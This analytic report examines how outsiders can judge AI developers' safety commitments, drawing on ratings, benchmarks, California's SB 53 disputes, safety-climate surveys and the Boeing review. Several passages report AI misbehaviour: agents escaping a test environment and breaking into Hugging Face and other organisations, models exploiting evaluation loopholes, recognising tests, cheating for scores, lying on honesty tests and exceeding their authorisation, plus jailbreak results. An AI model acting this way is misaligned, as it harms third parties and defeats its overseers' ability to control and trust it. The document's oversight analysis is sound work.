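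The discretion also helps employers that expect a bad audit, because they can avoid the requirement by instructing managers to treat the tool's score as one factor among several. An applicant who avoided employers without an audit would rule out nearly all of them, and avoiding those whose audits showed some bias would punish a few of the companies that had complied.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mostly on complaints and had received two. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and three-quarters didn't reach the right office. A job applicant rarely knows that software has rejected them, so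 a lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers comply.

The AI safety laws leave less room for this ambiguity, because they use computing power and revenue to determine which companies are covered. If a company clearly above both limits has no framework, it has broken the law. But to check whether a company is above the limits, outsiders need to know how much computing power went into its model. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that developers disclosed less about this in 2025, according to a university index of company openness. A developer near the limit could then say nothing, and outsiders would face the same ambiguity as in New York.

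### Tests of the models

Testing a model avoids judging a company by its documents, but a safety test can measure something other than safety. Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety showed this in their 2024 study *Safetywashing*. They ran many language models through ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, combined each model's results into one score for general capability, and compared these scores with the models' results on safety tests.

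Scores on several safety tests correlated strongly with model capability. The correlation was around 0.8 for a test of ethical knowledge and for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. A developer could therefore report "safer" models each year just by making them larger. Other tests, such as one for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), had little relation to capability, so a good score was better evidence that someone had worked on the problem.

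The AI Safety Index uses safety benchmarks as part of its evidence on current harms. A rich developer with a strong model may gain a few points there without special effort. One of the index's reviewers described passing such tests as "basic functionality".

Testing has also become harder since then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A more capable model might therefore get a better safety score partly because it recognises the test.

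Newer tests show large differences in behaviour between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on a set of 17 benchmarks from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. One measured how often a model cheats to get a good score instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. But a customer looking for the most careful developers would get a different ranking from the test of hidden malicious instructions, where two other Google models did best, following them only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time.

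Gray Swan says it pays for these evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a possible conflict of interest when OpenAI's model ranks first. But the tests are repeatable, so anyone with access to the same models could check the results.

### Whether ratings reward good writing

A company can raise its framework score by hiring a better writer or having an AI model draft the framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether a commitment is present, not whether the process behind it works. A developer could therefore score well for having danger thresholds even if it set them far too high. The Future of Life Institute found a similar gap between policy and practice in whistleblowing, where its reviewers thought Meta's policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a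 non-disparagement agreement.

If the scores depended only on writing, though, they should be much closer together, because every framework is public. A company that copied its rivals' best provision for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and a lawyer could do the copying in a week. Companies haven't done this, which suggests that some provisions commit a company to more than writing them down. The clearest example is a dedicated executive for risk. Anthropic scored 75% for describing one, three companies scored 25%, and the median was zero. Any company can write that it has such an executive, but it then has to appoint one or be caught in a lie.

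Another possible explanation is that companies don't copy because few customers read the ratings, so they would gain little. A low score might then mean only that the company made no effort to score well, and a high score might come from an enthusiastic policy team with no power over releases. The spread in scores alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

Specific commitments are also useful because outsiders can check them later. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. xAI had previously dropped some thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that its Grok 4 model exceeded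 the cyber thresholds in the earlier draft.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) similarly argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in the disclosures SB 53 requires, because these create a written record that regulators can use if a claim turns out to be false. This is plausible for claims that give a number or a name, but less so for a claim that testing was "appropriate". The argument also depends on someone eventually discovering that a claim is false.

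Large differences between documents' scores therefore provide some information, mostly about which companies are willing to make specific commitments. A company scoring 8% has made almost no commitments that outsiders can hold it to. A one-point difference, such as 33% versus 34% or 20% versus 21%, could easily be due to the quality of the writing.

### Ratings and later incidents

The best test of a rating would be whether low-rated companies later have more accidents, but nobody seems to have published such a study for AI developers. One case that counts against the Index occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face days after the Index had ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment.

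A single case is weak evidence of whether the Index's grades predict incidents, and even a proper study would be difficult. With nine companies, one or two chance incidents could reverse the result. The companies at the top of the Index also have some of the most capable and widely used models, so they have more opportunities for incidents. And because the Index now includes past incidents among its indicators, a researcher would have to remove them before using the grades to predict new ones. Otherwise, a company with a long record of incidents would make the grades look more predictive than they were.

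Incident counts also depend on what developers notice and disclose. Suppose a careful developer has 5 incidents in a year, notices 4 and discloses them all, while a careless one has 20 and discloses 2. Counting disclosures would make the careful developer look twice as dangerous. A fair comparison would need incidents reported by victims or outside investigators, and a measure of how heavily people used each company's models.

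## Cases from AI developers: the first tests of a law, and costly acts no law required

A watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, and a promise that OpenAI had written itself. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked another company, and in November California sued OpenAI. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic have also taken expensive steps that no law clearly required, such as holding back a finished model or pausing training.

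### GPT-5.3-Codex: a promise with two readings

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework requires OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a High model.

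OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, describes the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI did so as a precaution, because the model had passed all three tests the company uses as warning signs and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the threshold.

The safeguards OpenAI then described were mostly against misuse by customers. They included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and checking the identity of some users. The framework also has safeguards against misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research while the company uses it internally. The watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards against misalignment in place before release. OpenAI replied that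 it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI argued in its defence that the misalignment safeguards apply only to a model that combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's existing wording "ambiguous" and said it would clarify this meaning in future versions. It also said, based on indirect tests and its internal experts' judgement, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

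This defence has two weaknesses. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, so it was relying on the absence of a capability it couldn't measure well. The Midas Project added that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, according to Model Republic, which shares the Midas Project's view of the case.

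In OpenAI's favour, it published the facts that its critics used. Its system card states that the company monitored its internal models after the fact, and that this would not have been adequate under the stricter reading. The card also reports that outside testers submitted 21 attempts at a "universal jailbreak", a way of getting past the safeguards on a range of harmful requests. Six succeeded completely and 14 partly. The British government's AI Security Institute built another in about ten hours.

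A review done only for show would probably not have produced these findings. But OpenAI judged that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the launch and said it would fix them later. That may have been a sound decision, since the company had other layers of protection, but outsiders did not see it give up much to act on the findings. The system card is therefore better evidence of serious testing than of willingness to lose sales.

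California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action over the launch seems to have followed. After the July attack, Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI's models now clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*). His argument is strong for the models OpenAI was running in July but weak for the model it released in February, because one of the July models was newly released and the other was more capable still.

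### Why enforcing a company's own words rewards vague ones

Johnston called the minimum set by SB 53 very low, because a developer can adopt whatever plan it likes and then only has to follow it and be honest about it. OpenAI got into trouble because its plan was specific enough for someone to argue that the company had violated it. If the plan had promised only "proportionate safeguards" for dangerous models, the Midas Project would have had much less basis for arguing that.

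Whether legal enforcement makes promises more informative depends on what developers stand to gain and lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a specific promise earns either kind of developer $20 million in reputation over a year. There is a 30% chance that the promise will become inconvenient, in which case keeping it would cost an image-driven developer $90 million and a committed one $50 million. Without a law, breaking it costs $40 million in lost reputation. The image-driven developer therefore plans to break the promise if it becomes inconvenient. It makes the promise because its expected loss of $12 million is less than the $20 million it gains.

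Now suppose a law adds 30 in fines and legal trouble. The image-driven developer's expected loss rises to 21, so it no longer makes the promise. The committed developer still makes it, because it plans to keep its word at an expected cost of 15, and outsiders can now tell the two apart. But a committed developer might break a promise by accident, or face a lawsuit from someone who reads the wording differently. If there is a 10% chance of this, at a cost of 70, the promise costs it another 7 on average and is no longer worth making. Both developers then write something vague, and outsiders can't tell which one is committed.

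Anthropic seems to have reacted to this incentive. It supported SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate compliance framework instead of submitting its fuller voluntary policy. Model Republic describes the compliance framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic may have had good reasons for separating the two, since a company can revise a voluntary policy as it learns without risking a lawsuit over each change. But the separation leaves the most specific promises where the law is least able to enforce them.

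The general wording of Google's framework leaves room for interpretation. Google promises a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson told Model Republic that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Model Republic therefore suspected that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model. Nobody outside Google could determine, in time to affect the launch, whether the increase was "material".

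A legislature could reduce the reward for vagueness by having someone other than the developers write the standards. Model Republic points to financial auditing, where a non-profit board overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, so companies don't choose the rules that auditors check them against. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 may benefit from being open-ended, because AI is changing too quickly for policymakers to know the best standards. Both could be right about different parts of a framework. Perhaps nobody yet knows how to measure long-range autonomy, but a rule could still require a developer to say, before it has a model to sell, which test it will use and what result would trigger the safeguards.

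### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face got in touch. The agents ran on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

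OpenAI also promises in its framework to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the attack, Calvin and Johnston both thought the models seemed to have reached that level. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for dispute, because it refers to security flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this attack might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions on this point, but said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers.

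OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focuses on much larger disasters than California's SB 53 does. It counts harm as "severe" only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, whereas the law's thresholds are more than 50 people or $1 billion. An accident that killed 500 people could therefore be catastrophic under the law but fall below the framework's threshold. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller risks.

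After the attack, OpenAI published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations and created a procedure for disclosing further incidents. It called the attack a "warning shot" and promised to spend significantly more on intervening quickly when agents misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

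That admission is revealing because the researchers gave their advice before the attack, when following it would have cost money and earned no public credit. It suggests that OpenAI employed people who cared about the problem but didn't follow their advice on this point. A company could reject such advice without being indifferent to safety, for example if it had to choose between several safety projects. An outsider reading OpenAI's published policies would not have known about the disagreement.

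### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while failing to follow its internal policies. He blames a culture that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped. No court has ruled on these allegations.

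The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and does not mention SB 53. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, also describes claims only under these two older laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the unfair competition law covers "unlawful" practices as well as unfair or fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle argue a breach of SB 53 under it. The suit therefore tests whether a state can hold an AI developer to its public statements about safety, but it may not test SB 53.

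Attorney General Bonta may have sued under older laws because of the limits of SB 53, though he may have had other reasons. SB 53's ban on misleading statements concerns catastrophic risk, and an attack that stole data and injured nobody may not count as a catastrophe. The older laws cover a wider range of conduct and allow a court to order changes. Bonta wants the judge to stop the unsafe practices and make OpenAI give up any profits from them. He seeks fines of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements.

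Bonta's complaint cites more than 80 occasions during testing on which agents escaped OpenAI's control. The company reported this number to his office but had publicly disclosed fewer. IBTimes UK cautions that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face, while the state points to a case in June in which an agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that the complaint also lists cases at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, and that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

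OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found. Anthropic and Meta have said that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have. If the problem is as common as OpenAI suggests, an incident of this kind doesn't distinguish one developer from another. The number of incidents might distinguish them, but nobody has published a comparable figure for the other companies, and a developer that monitored its agents less would find fewer incidents.

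The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and says it sent back public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. Both accounts could be true, because a company can brief investigators and still withhold the documents they need to check what it said.

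A trial could produce those documents. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence before trial might give a fuller account of what happened, though she notes that a settlement could prevent this. Outsiders would learn most from evidence of what OpenAI's managers knew before July and what they decided to do about it.

The case may also affect how openly developers report their own failures. Part of the complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If candour can lead to a lawsuit, it becomes a riskier signal to send, especially for a developer with more to hide. But a developer with little to hide may also decide to publish less. A court could reduce this deterrent by treating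 prompt disclosure as a reason for a lighter penalty.

### Holding back Claude

Anthropic had a first version of its Claude model in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but did not offer it to the public until March 2023. Anthropic said it had not wanted to speed up the race to build more capable AI. CSET treated the delay as a costly signal.

Anthropic probably lost a lot by waiting, although nobody can calculate how much. ChatGPT became the product that most people associated with AI, and Anthropic could not get back the months in which its own product might have taken that place. A developer that cared mainly about its image would have had little reason to wait, because few customers or journalists were watching Anthropic in 2022 and no regulator was threatening it.

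The delay may have had other explanations. Anthropic was a young company and may not have been ready to serve millions of users, and nobody could have known how popular a chatbot would become. If its managers expected a small market, they thought they were giving up much less than they were. Outsiders also heard the reason from Anthropic itself, at a time when a reputation for caution could help it recruit. The delay is still fairly good evidence about the people who ran the company then, but weaker evidence about how they would act now, with far more revenue at stake.

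### A pledge to pause, and why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards fell short, but it removed that promise in February 2026. The promise would have cost the company nothing until it had to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Simple arithmetic supports part of his argument. Suppose five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 9.6%. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the chance falls to about 7.8%. It falls by less if customers move to a more careless rival. A developer could care a great deal about safety and still doubt that this reduction justified losing its place at the frontier. But this was equally true when Anthropic made the promise, and outsiders had relied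 on that promise as evidence of what the company would do under competitive pressure.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the policy created "enormous" pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the dangerous capabilities that would trigger a pause, though he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. His account suggests that people inside Anthropic took the pledge to pause seriously, since an empty promise would have put no pressure on anyone. It also shows how a strict promise can distort the measurements it depends on. OpenAI had a similar incentive in February to conclude that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

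In 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard policies like this pledge once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that reduced returns. They thought that even a company that starts out committed to safety has to behave more like one driven by its image to keep its funding.

A developer concerned mainly with its image might well have kept the pledge and interpreted it narrowly when the time came, which would have attracted less criticism than publicly removing it. Anthropic's openness therefore counts slightly in its favour. But the pledge now looks like a weaker signal than it did, because dropping it seems to have done the company little harm. For example, Anthropic's overall grade in the Future of Life Institute's ratings was the same in July 2026 as in December 2025.

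### Pauses after the attack

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026. OpenAI said in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations. In an August post, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a broader pause affecting its most capable models.

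These pauses delayed the companies' work, which is a serious disadvantage when rivals are close behind. But an image-driven developer would also have had strong reasons to pause after a widely publicised attack, because a second one would have brought more lawsuits and lost customers. Suppose a committed developer would pause in 80% of such situations with or without publicity, while an image-driven one would pause in 10% of cases without publicity and 70% with it. If half of all developers are committed, a pause without publicity raises the probability that a developer is committed from 50% to 89%, while a pause with publicity raises it only to 53%.

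OpenAI's pause may not have been entirely voluntary either. In early August, the company had said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was at the Critical level, and in its framework it had promised to halt development of such models until it had specified the right safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so the law may have required part of the pause. Pauses are also easy to reverse and hard to check. Outsiders can't see which training runs a company has stopped, or whether it has moved the staff and computers to other work that brings the next model closer.

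OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Shelving the release was more expensive than fixing a flaw after launch, as OpenAI had chosen to do with GPT-5.3-Codex. But the company could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and the AI safety start-up Gray Swan has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is a repaired version, OpenAI lost some weeks of sales rather than a whole product.

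A model that exceeds its authority is also a commercial problem, because clients don't want an agent that does things they haven't allowed. After July, OpenAI had reason to fear regulators as well. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, which outsiders had little reason to assume in February. It is weaker evidence on whether the tests would have stopped this launch if Hugging Face had never been attacked.

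### What the required and voluntary acts revealed

The Midas Project needed only a few days to compare OpenAI's framework with the GPT-5.3-Codex system card and find what it considered a broken promise. Outsiders couldn't check the training pauses in a similar way because the companies didn't publish the necessary records. Even when every developer produces them, required documents have the advantage that critics can compare them with a company's later conduct. OpenAI published system cards long before SB 53, but under the law a mismatch between a system card and the framework could have legal consequences.

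The comparison still didn't show why the mismatch existed. OpenAI may have skimped on safety, or it may have sincerely read its own wording differently. Anthropic's delay of Claude is stronger evidence of motive, because it was expensive, impossible to undo and largely unobserved. But outsiders rarely hear about such decisions, and when they do, it is usually from a company that benefits from telling them. Other developers may have held back models without saying so.

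OpenAI has since asked California to make some of its new precautions compulsory. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. Supporting such a rule puts a company at less of a disadvantage than taking the precautions alone, because its rivals would have to pay for them too, and a company that has already built the monitoring would have less to spend than one that hasn't. The proposal could prevent another attack like the one in July. But if monitoring were required, outsiders could no longer learn anything from the fact that a developer monitors its agents, and would have to find out how quickly it notices when one escapes.

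## What employees and safety surveys reveal

Employees who carry out a required review know whether they had time to follow up an odd result, and whether a manager had already set the launch date. A report written for the regulator may leave out both. This knowledge would help outsiders most when developers all follow the same rules and produce similar documents. But employees may fear for their jobs, own shares in the company or see only a small part of what it does.

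### Asking workers what managers put first

Safety climate is employees' shared perception of how their workplace handles safety in practice. Researchers measure it by surveying workers on how strongly they agree with statements such as "safety takes priority over output here", then averaging the answers for a team or a site.

*Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of many such studies. Across 13 samples covering 421 work groups, the correlation between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries was −0.39, on a scale where 0 means two things are unrelated and −1 means one always falls in step as the other rises. The correlation was only −0.14 when researchers compared each person's answers with that person's own accidents. One worker's accident record depends heavily on luck, which partly averages out over a group.

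The group figure includes an upward adjustment for imprecise measurement. An outsider would have to use the imprecise measurements, for which the correlation is −0.34. If scores and accident rates both followed a bell curve, the group with the better score would have fewer accidents in about 61% of comparisons between two groups, a little better than the 50% expected by chance.

A worker in a bad mood might both complain about managers and remember more accidents, which would inflate the correlation. Christian and colleagues found no sign of this. The group correlation was weaker with accidents that workers reported themselves (−0.21) than with official injury records (−0.42), although only two samples used self-reports.

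A bigger problem is that studies have often compared a survey with injuries that happened before it, as Beus and colleagues (2010) point out in *Safety Climate and Injuries*. Workers who have just seen a colleague hurt may think less of their managers, so low survey scores could be a result of accidents rather than a warning of them. A 2006 review by Sharon Clarke is somewhat reassuring, because the correlation between safety climate and accidents was stronger in the six studies that counted later accidents (0.35) than in the 25 that counted earlier ones (0.22). But *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) concludes that the link from safety climate to behaviour to accidents is less clear-cut than researchers commonly assume.

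Christian and colleagues also separated "compliance", meaning safety behaviour that employers generally require, from "participation", which is often voluntary. At group level, safety climate correlated at 0.40 with compliance and 0.59 with participation. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the correlations differ, but signalling theory would predict a difference in this direction, since people in a bad safety climate may still do what the rules require and skip the rest.

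### Nuclear plants under one regulator

All American nuclear power plants answer to the same federal regulator, so they are a good place to test whether a staff survey can distinguish organisations that face the same requirements. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) analysed a 2010 survey of 63 of the 65 plant sites. Two of the researchers worked for the regulator and one for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's oversight body.

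The survey organisers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each site, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The researchers cut the questionnaire from 110 statements to 60, dropping those that confused people, repeated one another or had little to do with the rest. They compared each site's average score with 11 measures of its performance in the same year and the next. The table shows six of them.

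| Measure of poor performance | Correlation with survey score, 2010 | Correlation with survey score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that suggest wider problems | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
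| Workplace accidents | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. Some of the measures overlap, so the evidence is a little weaker than that count suggests. Even so, staff evidently knew something about how well their plant was run that the shared rules didn't reveal. Morrow and colleagues warn that one survey can't show whether a good safety culture causes good performance, but outsiders can use the scores without knowing that, as they can with a safety certificate.

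Some survey questions were much more useful than others. Almost everyone agreed strongly with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Answers to these questions averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little relation to how the plants performed. Staff differed more when they judged their managers, and those answers were more informative. Sites where staff rated the training highly had fewer emergency shutdowns that year, with a correlation of −0.46, but the correlation with shutdowns the following year was only −0.09.

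The survey also needed many respondents at each site. Judging from the published statistics, only about 6% of the variation in people's overall scores came from differences between sites, and the rest came from disagreement among people at the same site. With an average of 46 respondents per site, about 73% of the variation in site averages reflected real differences between sites. With five per site, that share would have been about 23%, and the averages would mostly have depended on who happened to answer.

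Even a survey designed to find differences can miss them. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* describes one plant where a specialised scale did not distinguish between groups that should have differed.

### Interviews at Boeing

A questionnaire can show that staff distrust their managers' safety efforts, but interviews are better for finding out why. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of how the company managed safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose the experts, who began work in March 2023. They read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions, and drew on over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour.

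The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* describes a wide gap between Boeing's written procedures and what its staff understood. In a 2015 settlement with the FAA, Boeing pledged to introduce a safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. The FAA accepted the system in 2020. The panel agreed that the procedures reflected international and American standards, but it thought Boeing had written them mainly to satisfy those standards. Many employees couldn't explain what the system was for or how it worked.

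Constant changes to the documents added to the confusion. When Boeing revised its main manual between 2022 and 2023, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite". AI developers also often leave out changes when they describe revisions to their safety frameworks, but at Boeing even the employees who were supposed to follow the manual weren't told what had changed.

Boeing required all its employees to take training in the system in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The panel saw progress in the course's move from academic material to realistic scenarios. But Boeing measured how many people had finished the course, not whether they could apply it. Many employees understood little of the system, which an outsider with only the completion figures would have had no reason to suspect.

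The panel also examined Speak Up, a confidential online channel for reporting concerns that Boeing launched in 2019. Employees doubted that it would keep them anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Boeing did not consistently record those conversations in its safety system, and some managers who set pay and promotions might also have to investigate reports from their own part of the company. California also requires large AI developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. If a developer's channel receives no reports, its staff could have no concerns or could distrust the channel.

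Complaints to someone outside the company may be easier to interpret. The nuclear plants where staff saw less of a "questioning attitude" among their colleagues had more complaints to the regulator, both in the same year and the next. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people take their concerns outside the company when they lose confidence in the internal process.

More than 1,000 Boeing employees certify parts of the company's work on the FAA's behalf, much like auditors paid by their client. Boeing had reorganised this group to protect its members from pressure. The panel thought the new structure was better but still left room for retaliation through pay and furlough rankings. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them new assignments that they hadn't requested.

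Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. If the briefing had any effect, it probably made them more guarded, so conditions may have been worse than the panel heard. But people with a grievance may have talked more freely, and the panel doesn't say how many interviewees held each view. The panel also studied only one manufacturer, so an airline can't tell whether Boeing's staff were unusually confused or whether staff at any company with so many procedures would be just as confused.

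As in the Nimrod case, such confusion is poor evidence of motive. The panel examined commitment more directly when it asked Boeing for evidence that the company put safety above all other priorities. It found none that matched Boeing's own descriptions. It also calculated that product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus awarded to executives for 2022.

The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking whether each one was completed, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Someone would have to interview the staff again to learn whether the changes worked.

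### A month of training and an exam

An anecdote from an online discussion of safety culture at AI companies gives some reason to doubt that better training would close such a gap. One participant's wife had worked in a high-containment laboratory with dangerous viruses, including the one that causes Covid. Nobody could enter without completing about a month of safety training and passing an exam. By this account, staff still put off replacing filters and batteries when their protective suits signalled that it was time, and regularly stayed up all night to finish experiments. There was also a rumour that someone had taken a mobile phone inside.

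This second-hand story about one unnamed laboratory can't show how common such behaviour is, but it illustrates how little an exam may reveal about conduct. The staff had advanced degrees and knew what they were working with. Christian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between safety knowledge and safe behaviour, but the correlation between knowledge and accidents was only −0.11 and could have been due to chance. The accident figure comes from just three studies with 461 people, so knowledge may matter more than it suggests.

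Participants in the discussion gave two explanations for why trained people break rules. The participant who told the story blamed the overconfidence that comes from cutting corners many times without harm, much like the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Another, who had talked to people working in biology, said that some rules are stricter than the danger seems to justify, such as washing one's hands for fifteen minutes after a spill. Staff conclude that these rules exist to protect the institution from blame, and learn to ignore them.

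If pointless rules are the problem, a regulator should cut them so that people take the rest seriously. If the problem is overconfidence, cutting rules might make it worse, and unannounced checks would be a better remedy. The story fits overconfidence better, since replacing a worn-out filter is a sensible precaution. But people who have learned to ignore pointless rules may ignore sensible ones out of habit.

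Nobody seems to have tested this by shortening the rulebook at some randomly chosen laboratories and checking whether staff then followed the remaining rules more often. Boeing's experience offers only indirect support, because its employees had lost track of the procedures rather than dismissed them as silly.

### What staff at AI developers have said

Employees of AI developers have mostly spoken out one at a time, and often after leaving. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic, a rival, later that month.

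The most specific complaints have been about time. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week, and that staff had received invitations to a launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. One person involved in the testing said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but was not the best way to do them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient.

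In both cases, OpenAI could truthfully have said that it had tested the models before release. The staff added that the launch date seemed to have determined the length of the review, which outsiders need to know to judge whether the tests could have stopped a launch. Their claims were also specific enough for the company to answer. By contrast, when the researcher Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he wrote about how hard it was to let one's values govern one's actions. That may have been a serious warning, but outsiders can't check it against anything the company did.

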